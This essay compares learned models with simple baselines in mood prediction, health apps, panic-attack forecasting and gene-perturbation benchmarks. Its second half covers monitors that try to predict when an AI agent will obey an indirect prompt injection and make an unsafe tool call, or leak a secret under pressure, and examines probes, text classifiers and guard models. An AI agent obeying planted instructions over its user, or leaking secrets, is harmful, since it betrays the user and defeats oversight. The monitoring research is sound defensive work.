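None of the six lifts is significantly above zero. The largest, 1.82 points, comes from only 31 people, too few to establish a small benefit or rule one out.

The way the baseline was calculated could explain the p-values close to 1 in the last three rows, which suggest that the models were reliably worse than the baseline. DeMasi and colleagues calculated each personal baseline from all of a person's days, including the day to be predicted, but trained the model without that day. For a person with n days of data, leaving out that day raises the error of a plain average by a factor of n/(n − 1). Every participant had at least 30 days. With exactly 30, the factor is 1.034, which would turn 0.75 into 0.78, 0.81 into 0.84 and 1.10 into 1.14. The deficits are therefore about what one would expect from models that had learned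 only each person's average, and they don't show that the phone data made the predictions worse.

The participants were not psychiatric patients. DeMasi and colleagues point out that people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day. If so, a personal average would be easier to beat for them.

### Variance between people and within them

The total variance of any outcome splits into two parts:

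total variance = variance between categories + variance within categories

The between part is the variance of the category averages around the overall average, weighted by category size. The within part is the average variance of cases around their own category's average. A rule that uses only the category can explain all of the between part and none of the within part.

Suppose three people rate their mood out of ten on four days each. Anna reports 3, 4, 4 and 5, Ben reports 5, 6, 6 and 7, and Carla reports 7, 8, 8 and 9. Their averages are 4, 6 and 8, and the overall average is 6. The ratings' squared distances from 6 add up to 38, of which 32 come from differences between the three people and only 6 from each person's good and bad days.

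Here is how four predictors do on these twelve reports. The share of total variance explained is 1 minus the squared error divided by 38. For the share of variance within people, the divisor is 6 instead.

| Predictor | Squared error | Total variance explained | Variance within people explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 38 | 0% | less than 0% |
| Each person's own average | 6 | 84% | 0% |
| Own average, moved half a point the right way on good and bad days | 1.5 | 96% | 75% |
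| Own average, moved half a point the wrong way on good and bad days | 13.5 | 64% | −125% |

The last predictor forecasts a better mood on every bad day and a worse one on every good day. Anyone who used it to decide when to offer help would offer it on the wrong days, yet it explains 64% of the total variance. A published figure of 64% or even 84% therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell a person's good days from the bad ones.

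A model can also learn each person's average without being given their name. If Anna's phone is usually in one part of town and Carla's in another, location is enough to tell them apart. Similarly, a classifier that reads a tool call can infer which tool is being used, and it will then reproduce much of the lookup table whether or not it has learned anything else.

An average is harder to beat when the between part of the variance is larger. In the earlier example with six tools, the tool name accounts for only about a third of the variance in whether a call is unsafe, which leaves a classifier much more to explain than a mood model has. Even so, the lookup table reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on those calls. About 90% of the pairs of one unsafe and one safe call involve two different tools, and the table can order most of those correctly from the names. It cannot order pairs from the same tool,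 so ranking within a context is a useful separate test.

### Health apps and panic attacks

Allgaier and Pryss (2024), in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, ran a similar comparison on seven datasets from health apps. Users had repeatedly answered short questionnaires about tinnitus, Covid symptoms, mental health, physical health or stress, and the task was to predict a user's next answer to one question. The learned models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One simple rule predicted that the user would repeat their last answer, and another predicted the user's typical answer so far. Two other rules did the same but ignored which user had given each answer.

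Allgaier and Pryss ranked eight approaches on each dataset, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks. When the test users were those who had signed up last, the rule that repeated the user's last answer averaged 3.29, and the rule that predicted the user's typical answer averaged 3.57. Four versions of the forest, which differed in how the data were split or prepared, ranged from 2.29 to 4.33. The two rules that ignored the user came last, at 6.86 and 7.71.

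The forests' best result needs some discounting. The score subtracted a penalty for variation during validation, and the top version varied little because it ignored which answers came from the same user. Allgaier and Pryss consider its rank an overestimate. But they also left the forests untuned to keep results comparable between datasets, and a tuned model might have done better. When test users were chosen at random, two versions of the forest ranked above both personal rules. Ranks also don't show how large the differences were.

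Predicting the user's last answer was the best simple rule on four datasets, and predicting their typical answer was best on the other three. If a person's state lasts for days or weeks, an average over their whole history is too weak a baseline, and a model that beats it may have learned only that a person's state today resembles their state yesterday.

This weakness is central to *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* (Kairamkonda, Cherian and colleagues, 2026). College students in the study wore Oura rings, which record sleep, activity and heart rate. Each of the 39 students analysed had their own logistic regression, which used seven days of ring data to predict whether the student would report a panic attack in the following week. Another 148 students had ring data and had reported an attack, but their records could not be used to test a model,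 mostly because the training or test period contained only one outcome, either attack or no attack.

Kairamkonda and colleagues also report a "lift", but it is a different measure from user lift:

lift = PR AUC / share of the student's test periods with a panic attack

PR AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of attacks caught as the alarm threshold varies. A random ranking scores roughly the share of periods with an attack, so a lift of 1 means chance. User lift is a difference from a personal baseline, so 0 means no improvement.

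Across all 39 students, the personal models had a pooled lift of 1.17, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 1.25 and a p-value of 0.035. A single model for everyone had a lift of 0.99. Dividing by each student's own rate of attacks partly removes the effect of the personal average, since a constant prediction for one student gets a lift of about 1. But pooling can bring back differences between students. According to the study, the pooled lift expected by chance need not be exactly 1 if the predictions reflect who has attacks more often. With three other algorithms, the pooled lift was between 1.10 and 1.13 and the intervals also excluded 1, but no p-value was below 0.16.

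The more telling comparison is with a model that used only the attacks reported in the same seven days. That model had a lift of 1.14, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.29, and adding the ring data raised the lift to 1.17. Kairamkonda and colleagues did not test this difference of 0.03, and they state that the added value of the ring data has not been established. The headline interval of 1.05 to 1.25 is for the gap between the model and chance, but a reader deciding whether the ring is worth wearing needs an interval for the 0.03 difference.

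The study also used a clustering algorithm to divide the students by test results into 8 whose models fitted well, with a lift of 2.26, and 31 whose models fitted poorly, with a lift of 1.09 and an interval from 0.98 to 1.17. With about 24 test periods per student, some models will score high by luck, and grouping the high scorers together guarantees that group a high average. The maximum possible lift also differed between the groups. A student with attacks in 49% of test periods, the average in the poorly fitting group, cannot have a lift above 2.04, while one with attacks in 28%, the average in the other group, can reach 3.57. Kairamkonda and colleagues therefore present the groups as a description of their results, to be checked on new data.

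### Predicting the effect of altering a gene

Biologists can use tools derived from CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to turn a chosen gene up or down in a cell, which is called a perturbation. They then measure the activity, or expression, of thousands of other genes. Gene combinations are far too numerous to test in the laboratory, so several groups have built neural networks to predict the results. Some are foundation models, which their developers train on millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks.

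Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Because scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict perturbation effects, they added a linear step that converts these models' output into gene expression.

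The first test used an experiment in which biologists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. They measured the error as the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed expression, over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. One baseline predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added up the two known effects:

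prediction for A and B together = expression with A + expression with B − expression in untreated cells

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this addition, which used no data on pairs. By definition, addition cannot predict a surprising joint effect, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also checked whether the models could. The researchers identified 5,035 such effects among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model was better at finding them than the rule that predicts no change.

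The second test used three more datasets to check predictions for genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. It left out CPA, which is not designed for unseen genes, and scFoundation, which needed genes that were missing from the data. The baselines were the average expression over all perturbations in the training data and a simple linear model. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

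One learned model did consistently beat everything else. It was the same linear model, but it used a representation of the perturbations pretrained on a separate perturbation dataset. Pretraining on unperturbed cells had brought only a small benefit. So even a very simple model could beat the averages when it had earlier data on the same kind of question.

The benchmark covers only four datasets, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues chose because the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them. The team also ran the models mostly with default settings and with at most three days of fine-tuning. They asked the models' developers to check the code for mistakes. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the published figures are from the original code.

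### The perturbed mean and the matching mean

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, extended the comparison to ten datasets from five cell lines and tried to explain why averages do so well. They use two averages as baselines:

perturbed mean = average expression of all perturbed cells in the training data

matching mean for X and Y together = 1/2 × (average of cells with X perturbed + average of cells with Y perturbed)

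If the training data contain no cells with X perturbed, the perturbed mean replaces X's average, and likewise for Y. The matching mean is similar to a lookup table of tool names that assigns the overall rate to any unfamiliar tool.

The main score in this comparison, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed change from untreated cells. For single unseen genes, the perturbed mean scored higher than CPA, GEARS and scGPT on all ten datasets. On the 20 most changed genes alone, the perturbed mean scored higher or about the same on every dataset except three from one melanoma study, where scGPT scored higher. For pairs in which both genes were unseen, the matching mean scored 11% higher than GEARS, the next best method.

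The reason is that perturbed cells have a lot in common, whichever gene the experimenters chose. Many perturbations cause stress or stop cells from dividing. In one dataset, 46% of the perturbed cells were in the G1 phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of the untreated cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues call these shared differences systematic variation, and measure them by how closely the direction of the change after each perturbation matches that of the average change. Across the ten datasets, the models tended to score higher where this measure was higher, with a correlation of 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS.

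### Do the scores hide real skill?

One reply to these results is that if a score depends mainly on predicting the shared change, an average will do well, and a model that captures something about individual genes may score no higher for it.

A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose each perturbation moves a cell's expression by a shared change of length 3 and a specific effect of length 1, at right angles to each other. The average predicts only the shared change. Its cosine similarity to the truth, which behaves much like a correlation, is 3/√10 = 0.95, and its distance from the truth is 1. A model that predicts both parts correctly but adds an unrelated error of length 1.5 has a similarity of 10/(√10 × √12.25) = 0.90 and a distance of 1.5, so the average scores better on both measures. But subtracting the shared change leaves nothing of the average's prediction, while the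 rest of the model's prediction has a similarity of 0.55 to the specific effect.

Multiplying the example model's departures from the shared change by 0.31 would reduce its distance from 1.5 to 0.83, which is better than the average's distance. A model can therefore lose to an average because its departures are too large, even though they contain information that the average lacks.

Viñas Torné and colleagues then measured changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from untreated cells, which made all scores much lower. On single unseen genes, scGPT scored marginally higher than the other methods, including the perturbed mean. On pairs with neither gene seen, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative scores. The researchers also tested whether the predictions could separate perturbations that cause high chromosomal instability from those that cause little, which a constant average cannot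 do. The fine-tuned scGPT reached an AUROC of 0.73, and no other method was substantially above chance. However, the revised scores do not account for the strength of an effect and are of limited use for weak perturbations.

The objection is weaker for distance measures. Viñas Torné and colleagues found that RMSE, unlike Pearson delta, did not rise and fall with systematic variation, and the simple baselines also performed well on RMSE. The benchmark by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a distance as its main measure, so the problem with Pearson delta does not explain its result. Badly scaled predictions, as in the constructed example, could still explain part of it.

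Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer showed that the revised kind of score needs its own simple baseline. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, they first compared the plain average with GEARS and scGPT on three datasets. On Pearson delta over all genes, the average led GEARS by 0.07 and scGPT by 0.10. On the 20 most changed genes, scGPT beat the average on two of the three datasets and by 0.04 overall (p = 0.14). That p-value comes from ten training runs per dataset on a fixed test set, so it doesn't show how the gap would change with other test genes.

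Wong and colleagues then adjusted the average for the genes targeted in each experiment. If the experimenters had turned a gene down, the new rule predicted zero expression for that gene, and if they had turned it up, the rule predicted twice its average. The predictions for all other genes stayed the same. This "CRISPR-informed mean" beat scGPT by 0.11 over all genes and by 0.03 on the 20 most changed ones.

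The informed average also did well on a rank score, which measures how near the top the right prediction comes when all the predictions are sorted by similarity to the observed cells. The plain average makes the same prediction for every gene, so it can only rank at chance. The informed average ranked between 3.9 and 155 times better than scGPT, depending on the dataset. It adds only one piece of information to the plain average, the identity of the targeted gene, which the experimenters chose. A model can therefore beat the plain average on this score without capturing how one gene affects another.

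Viñas Torné and colleagues did not include such an informed average, so scGPT's small lead on their revised score could have the same trivial source. Its score of 0.73 for chromosomal instability is harder to explain that way, because changing one gene's value should hardly move a prediction towards either group.

Wong and colleagues also examined which parts of scGPT contributed to its scores. Training it from random weights instead of pretrained ones changed Pearson delta by only 0.004. Also removing the transformer, which relates genes to one another, changed the score by about 0.02 and made training about 20 times faster. Neither change in the score was significant.

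### The dispute in 2026

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It evaluated 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures, and the ranking of the methods depended on the measure. On raw expression, nearly any method reached correlations above 0.95 on most datasets, and perturbations with small effects scored best because the cells had hardly changed. On changes relative to untreated cells, perturbations with large effects scored best instead.

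Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning pushes foundation models' predictions towards the average. The predictions varied less between perturbations than the real cells did, and scGPT's moved closer to the population average the longer it trained. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the fine-tuning objective does not reward preserving the spread of the data. If so, a model may lose some of what it learned in pretraining before anyone tests it.

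Learned models did have successes in this benchmark. PerturbNet, a generative network that is not one of the large foundation models, was best at identifying which genes had changed, both for unseen single genes and for combinations. No method consistently predicted responses in new cell types.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, concludes that even fine-tuned foundation models cannot always outperform simple baselines. It shares its first author with the 2025 benchmark, so it is not independent support. However, it reports that a fine-tuned scGPT was among the three best methods in one comparison on a different task, combining data from different experiments.

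In these benchmarks, no foundation model consistently predicts the effect of an unseen perturbation more accurately than simple baselines. The evidence that such models have learned something about individual genes comes mostly from scGPT and from tests of sorting or ranking, where its advantage is often small. A laboratory that wants expression values has little reason to prefer scGPT to an average. A laboratory choosing which genes to test next needs a ranking, which a constant average cannot provide, and the baseline to beat for that use is the CRISPR-informed mean.

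## Monitors of tool-using agents: hidden states against word counts

A word-count classifier is nearly as simple as a per-category average, but it uses the text itself. It has become a hard baseline for monitors of AI agents to beat.

An agent that handles a user's emails and files also reads text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in that text, such as an order to delete a file. The agent may obey the instruction or carry on with the user's task. If a monitor could predict which, an overseer could intervene before the agent makes the harmful tool call.

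*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) compared several such monitors. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, and the cases came from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that pairs every user task in an application with every attacker's goal. Sinha used 40 user tasks in an office workspace and six attacker goals, for 240 attacked cases, plus the same 40 tasks without an attack. Qwen made an unsafe tool call in 141 of the attacked cases but not in the other 99. The tool call comes at the last of three steps in each case, so a monitor can give at most two steps' warning.

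### A probe, a text baseline and a tool rule

Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text in a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Sinha used those from layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers, at the last piece of text before the model generates its next action. One version, the nearest-centroid probe, separately averages the hidden states of the unsafe training cases and those of the other training cases, then scores a new case by which average is closer. Another, the logistic probe, learns a weight for each number and scores a case by the weighted sum.

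The text baseline is the same kind of classifier, using word counts instead of hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method, TF-IDF. Each word's value is the number of times it occurs in the prompt, scaled down if most prompts contain the word and up if few do. Sinha's version used 5,000 single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It doesn't require access to the agent's model, and it captures word order only within those pairs.

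The third monitor, a tool rule, checks whether the proposed call uses a tool on a list of unsafe ones. Its AUROC is 1.000 by definition, because Sinha labelled a case unsafe if the agent's first tool call named a tool on that list. A developer can use the rule to block a proposed call before it runs, but the rule cannot give a warning before the agent proposes the call. The label also does not cover attacks that work through the arguments of a tool the user's task needs.

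### A monitor that detected attacks but not obedience

A monitor trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the 139 others can do fairly well by recognising attacks, even if it cannot predict whether the agent will obey. This is because every unsafe case contains an attack and 40 of the others do not. Sinha calls the presence of an attack "exposure" and the agent's later unsafe call "commitment", and measured them separately. The nearest-centroid probe, trained on the mixed contrast of unsafe cases against all others, scored as follows.

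| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 141 unsafe against all 139 others | 0.736 |
| 99 attacked but safe against 40 clean (exposure) | 1.000 |
| 141 unsafe against 99 attacked but safe, all three steps | 0.629 |
| The same, using only the two steps before the action | 0.672 |

The probe ranked every attacked case above every clean one, but among attacked cases it was not far above chance. The overall figure of 0.736 is a weighted average of these two abilities:

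(99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1.000) / 139 = 0.736

The overall score therefore depends on how many clean cases the test set contains. With 400 equally easy clean cases instead of 40, the same probe would score 0.93 overall but would be no better at predicting obedience.

At its fixed threshold, the probe raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases and all 99 cases where the agent resisted, so its balanced accuracy among attacked cases was 50%.

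A little algebra suggests how this can happen. Let u, a and c be the average hidden states of the unsafe, the attacked-but-safe and the clean cases. The nearest-centroid probe compares a new case with u and with the average of all the others, and the difference between those two points is

u − (99a + 40c)/139 = (u − a) + 40/139 × (a − c)

The term u − a separates agents that will obey from agents that will resist, and a − c separates attacked prompts from clean ones. If a − c is more than about 3.5 times as long as u − a, the presence of an attack contributes more to the probe's direction than whether the agent will obey. A ratio that large is plausible because an attack adds a whole passage to the prompt.

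Probes trained with similar proportions of clean cases can learn different things. On another model, Mistral-7B, 40 of the 353 negative cases were clean, and the probe trained on the mixed contrast predicted commitment (0.835) but ranked clean cases as riskier than attacked ones (0.282 for exposure). On OLMo-2-7B, 40 of the 319 negatives were clean, and the probe predicted both exposure (0.957) and commitment (0.785). A team cannot tell from one overall score which of these a probe predicts, so it has to measure the two separately.

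Asking a language model directly gave a similar result. Sinha prompted Qwen to judge from the visible text, and it scored 0.985 on whether there was an attack (exposure) but only 0.615 on whether the agent would comply (commitment), even though it was predicting its own next action. A developer who tested this judge only on telling attacked cases from clean ones would overestimate how well it predicts compliance.

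Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found comparable confounds in an agent that works from screenshots. Their probe separated clean screens from screens with a malicious banner with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's message with gibberish of the same length. The AUROC interval for telling the malicious banner from the gibberish included 0.5, which is chance, but 20 screens of each kind were too few to rule out a moderate difference. For attacks in text, a classifier that used four numbers, one of them the difference in length between the prompt and its clean copy, scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. This classifier is useless in practice because a deployed monitor has no clean copy to compare with, but its perfect score shows that the test could not establish whether a monitor had recognised malicious content.

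### A tie after retraining

To fix this, Sinha retrained the monitors on attacked cases only, 141 unsafe and 99 safe, using only the steps before the tool call. Since every case now contains an attack, recognising one no longer helps a monitor tell unsafe cases from safe ones. Sinha split the cases into five folds for cross-validation and computed the 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of cases.

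| Monitor trained on attacked cases | AUROC, ordinary folds | Mean AUROC, folds grouped by user task |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.853 [0.799, 0.897] | 0.795 |
| TF-IDF text baseline | 0.855 [0.803, 0.901] | 0.780 |
| Nearest-centroid probe | 0.763 [0.691, 0.819] | 0.747 |
| Naive Bayes on the same text | 0.793 [0.737, 0.850] | 0.673 |

With ordinary folds, the logistic probe and the TF-IDF baseline score almost the same. Sinha computed a paired interval for the probe's score minus the baseline's, and the difference is −0.003, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.050. These data therefore rule out a large advantage for either monitor on this kind of test, but either could still be better by three or four hundredths.

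Both monitors have learned more than the average for each category. With the attacker's six goals as the categories, Sinha puts the highest possible score for a rule that uses only the goal at 0.63. When Sinha left each goal out of training in turn, the logistic probe still scored between 0.81 and 0.95 on the missing goal.

The result depends on which probe and which text baseline are compared. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats words as independent evidence, trails the logistic probe by 0.059, with a paired interval from 0.003 to 0.114. If Sinha had used only that baseline, he would have reported a statistically significant advantage for hidden states. If he had used only the nearest-centroid probe, which trails TF-IDF by 0.092 (0.022 to 0.164), he would have reported a significant advantage for the text baseline. Sinha writes that the claimed advantage of hidden states "largely dissolved"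 against a competent text baseline.

None of these monitors is ready to block calls without further checks. At a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe cases, the logistic probe would flag 34% of the cases in which the agent resisted, and the text baseline would flag 39%. Sinha did not measure how often the retrained monitors raise false alarms on clean traffic.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found a similar tie in a different setting. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and another pressed for it for up to 20 rounds. The monitors had to identify the call in which the first agent revealed the secret. Raghav compared each call only with calls from the same scenario and round, so a monitor that relied only on which rounds are risky would score exactly 0.5. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, which included 38 leaks, a probe on hidden states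 scored 0.98 and a text classifier trained on the same calls scored 0.96, a difference within the noise. A commercial monitor with no training on these calls scored 0.75. Raghav concludes that most of the probe's lead over the commercial monitor comes from training on labelled calls, and that hidden states add a small amount at most.

Raghav's study also shows that a confound can remain even when the cases are chosen carefully. When the rules allowed the agent to share the secret, the probe still flagged nearly every disclosure made just after the agent had read the secret. The probe had mostly learned to detect an upcoming disclosure, permitted or not. To train a monitor to detect violations, a team would need to include permitted disclosures among its safe examples.

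### When training and test share a task

In Sinha's data, each user task appears in six attacked cases, one for each attacker goal. If the cases are split into folds without keeping each task's cases together, then for any test case, about four of the other five cases with the same task are in the training data. A monitor can then recognise the task, for instance from the words "Yoga Class" in a calendar request, and predict what the agent did in those training cases, so it acts partly as a per-task average.

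Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all cases from one task together, so every test task is new. Grouping also reverses the order of the two leading monitors. Over four runs with different groupings, the probe averages 0.795 and the text baseline 0.780. This gap is weak evidence for hidden states because changing the grouping alone moves the baseline's score by five times as much, from 0.743 to 0.820. The probe's scores range from 0.780 to 0.806. For one of these groupings, Sinha reports a paired difference of 0.007, with an interval from −0.097 to 0.111. At that precision, detecting a true lead of 0.015 with 80% power would take about a hundred times as many user tasks, close to 4,000.

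Sinha ran the same comparison on two other models.

| Agent model | Probe, ordinary folds | Text, ordinary folds | Probe, grouped folds | Text, grouped folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

On Mistral, the text baseline leads the probe by 0.049 with ordinary folds but trails it by 0.050 with grouped folds. On all three models, the text baseline loses more than the probe when the test tasks are new, which suggests that word counts depend more on recognising familiar tasks. But all three models faced the same 40 tasks, so their results are not independent.

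### How many independent cases there are

Grouped folds correct the score, but the confidence interval needs a separate correction because six cases from one task provide less information than six cases from different tasks. For example, an agent that obeys one attacker while checking a calendar may well obey another during the same task.

The standard solution is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related cases (clusters) instead of single cases. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes it for veterinary tests. When Sinha used user tasks as the clusters, the interval for the probe's score of 0.853 widened by 56%, from [0.799, 0.897] to [0.767, 0.920].

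A short formula gives the approximate size of this effect for an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases per cluster, and r, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how much cases from the same cluster resemble each other. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, so dividing the number of cases by it gives an effective sample size. If 240 cases come from 40 tasks with six cases each, and r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The 240 cases are worth 120 independent ones, and the interval is √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as it would be without clustering. Clustering would make no difference if r were 0, while an r of 1 would give a design effect of 6, so each task would count as a single case.

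The same calculation can estimate r from how much an interval widens. Sinha's interval grew by a factor of 1.56, which corresponds to a design effect of about 2.4, an r of about 0.29 and an effective sample of roughly 98 cases. This is only a rough guide, since the formula is for averages and the score is an AUROC, but it shows why more attacks on the same tasks add little. On Mistral and OLMo-2, Sinha used two attack wordings, which doubled the attacked cases to 480, or 12 per task. If r stayed at 0.29, the effective sample would rise only from 98 to about 115, whereas 40 new tasks with six attacks each would double it.

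Even a weak resemblance between items in large clusters reduces the effective sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that many safety benchmarks contain families of prompts written from one template. With 25 prompts per family and a within-family correlation (r) of only 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. Kaur recommends that developers publish either r or the effective sample size next to their results.

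Intervals widened similarly in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, where each patient contributed several overlapping stretches of records. Resampling patients instead of stretches widened the intervals by median factors of 1.47 to 1.68 across three datasets. The worst case was a group of blood disorders with 21 positive examples from four patients, for which the AUROC of 0.71 had an interval from 0.43 to 0.99.

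Large effects can survive the correction. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) has 1,249 test items, made by varying 157 recorded agent sessions. Frontier models acted unsafely 5% to 7% of the time when a request could be fulfilled safely, and 27% to 40% of the time when it could not. The interval for this difference excluded zero for all 20 models tested, even though the researchers resampled the original sessions rather than the individual items.

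With few clusters, even a corrected interval can be too narrow. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from econometrics that the usual formulas for clustered data need about 50 clusters, and Sinha has 40. In simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that formula-based intervals need a correction for the degrees of freedom as well as for the effective sample size. With 40 clusters and the usual 39 degrees of freedom, the degrees-of-freedom correction raises the multiplier only slightly, from 1.96 to 2.02. With five clusters, the multiplier would be 2.78.

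### The case for the probe

Sinha reports that hidden states have an advantage in detecting exposure, transferring to new kinds of cases, and monitoring an agent whose visible text is sanitised or missing. For exposure, the probe's AUROC was 1.000, clearly ahead of the word-count methods naive Bayes (0.908) and TF-IDF (0.790). Its lead was much smaller over Qwen's own reading of the prompt, which scored 0.985 without any training.

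The evidence on transfer is mixed. Sinha trained the monitors on all 240 attacked workspace cases and tested them on attacks with four other wordings and on tasks from a travel application.

| Monitor | New attack wordings (33 of 160 unsafe) | Travel tasks (15 of 140 unsafe) | Both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-centroid probe | 0.756 | 0.837 | 0.724 |
| Logistic probe | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.529 |
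| TF-IDF text baseline | 0.794 | 0.717 | 0.723 |

The logistic probe tied with the text baseline on the original cases but does worse than it on both new sets. The nearest-centroid probe beats the baseline on travel tasks but does worse on new attack wordings, and their pooled scores are almost identical. The nearest-centroid probe's pooled score is lower than its score on either set because pooling also compares unsafe cases from one set with safe cases from the other, and the probe's scores run higher in one set. Sinha chose this probe as the main monitor after seeing these results, and calls the choice suggestive. The travel set has only 15 unsafe cases, and a team that adopted the probe for its lead there would lose 0.092 on familiar cases.

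Other studies give stronger reasons to expect word counts to fail when the vocabulary changes. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), naive Bayes was competitive with probes at recognising malicious prompts, with accuracies mostly above 95%. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks because the same telling keywords appear in training and test, and that its scores drop substantially when those keywords are held out. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier was significantly worse than a probe at recognising high-stakes conversations when both were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets.

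The largest gap comes from a different task. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests whether a second classifier can find the unsafe items that a safety classifier missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe on the safety classifier's hidden states caught between 29% and 81% of the missed items, while TF-IDF on the same text caught between 7% and 56%. TF-IDF trailed by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination. The researchers left the TF-IDF model's main setting at its default, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap, though perhaps not by 21.6 points.

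In Sinha's third situation, the overseer receives no text, or only text with the relevant parts removed. A word-count classifier then has little or nothing to work with, while a probe can still use the hidden states. The opposite restriction is more common. Developers who reach a model through a company's online interface usually see the text but not the hidden states, so they can use the trained text baseline but not a probe. Where both are available, compute is little reason to prefer one over the other. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as needing little compute because they reuse numbers that the model has already computed. This saves compute compared with running a second language model as the monitor, but counting words also takes little compute.

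## Agent guardrails and a robot safety critic: what repeated runs measure

Sinha measured uncertainty by resampling the test cases. Many researchers instead repeat an experiment several times and report the spread of the results after a ± sign. The meaning of that spread depends on what they changed between runs.

| What the team repeats | What changes between runs | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
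| The evaluation of one trained model | Random choices while the model generates its answers, and rounding on the hardware | Evaluation noise only |
| The training, with new seeds but the same data and test set | Initial weights and the order of the data | Training noise, but not test-set noise |
| The division of the data into a training set and a test set | The examples the model learns from and the examples it is tested on | A mixture of training noise and test-set noise, usually understated because the splits share examples |

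### Three runs of one guard model

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model of the same name that checks each tool call before an agent runs it. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 4,000 more. The training data include harmless uses of the same tools that appear in unsafe examples, so that the model cannot rely on the tool's name. In an early version, adding these harmless uses raised the F1 score on AgentHarm-Traj from 69.2 to 75.2.

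They evaluated the finished model three times, restarting the evaluation software and the model server before each run. The model always chose its most probable output, so little could change between runs. The last column of the table below shows the standard error from test-set noise, calculated with the usual formula for a proportion and assuming that steps are independent.

| Model and test set | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs | Standard error from test-set noise |
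|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard, AgentDojo-Traj (1,220 steps) | 95.7% | 0.30 points | 0.58 points |
| TS-Guard, AgentDojo-Traj | 91.7% | 0.19 points | 0.79 points |
| StepGuard, AgentHarm-Traj (416 of its steps) | 73.8% | 0.37 points | 2.2 points |
| TS-Guard, AgentHarm-Traj | 76.2% | 0.77 points | 2.1 points |

On AgentHarm-Traj, TS-Guard leads by 2.4 points. This lead could easily be chance, because the unpaired interval is plus or minus 5.9 points when test-set noise is included. The lead would be almost five standard errors if the spread over three runs were the only uncertainty.

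StepGuard's 4-point lead on AgentDojo-Traj is better supported. Its unpaired interval is plus or minus 1.9 points and would include zero only if the design effect were above four. StepGuard's accuracy and F1 score on these steps imply a balanced accuracy of 96% to 97%, about four points above that of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's lookup table, although the table was fitted to other AgentDojo steps. So StepGuard has probably learned more than which tools are risky. But it still makes some of the table's mistakes. Zheng and colleagues sorted its 307 false alarms across five benchmarks by cause, and 134 were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

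The paper says that the three runs do not measure variation between independently trained models. Its closest evidence on this comes from two early versions with the same starting weights and settings. One was trained on 3,000 examples, and the other on the 2,814 left after the researchers removed examples whose tools resembled those in the benchmarks. The first version's accuracy on AgentDojo-Traj was 91.3% and the second's was 94.3%, a difference ten times the standard deviation over repeated evaluations. The second version also did better on two of the other three benchmarks. Because the training data differed, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results came from chance in training.

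### Seven more correct traces out of 100

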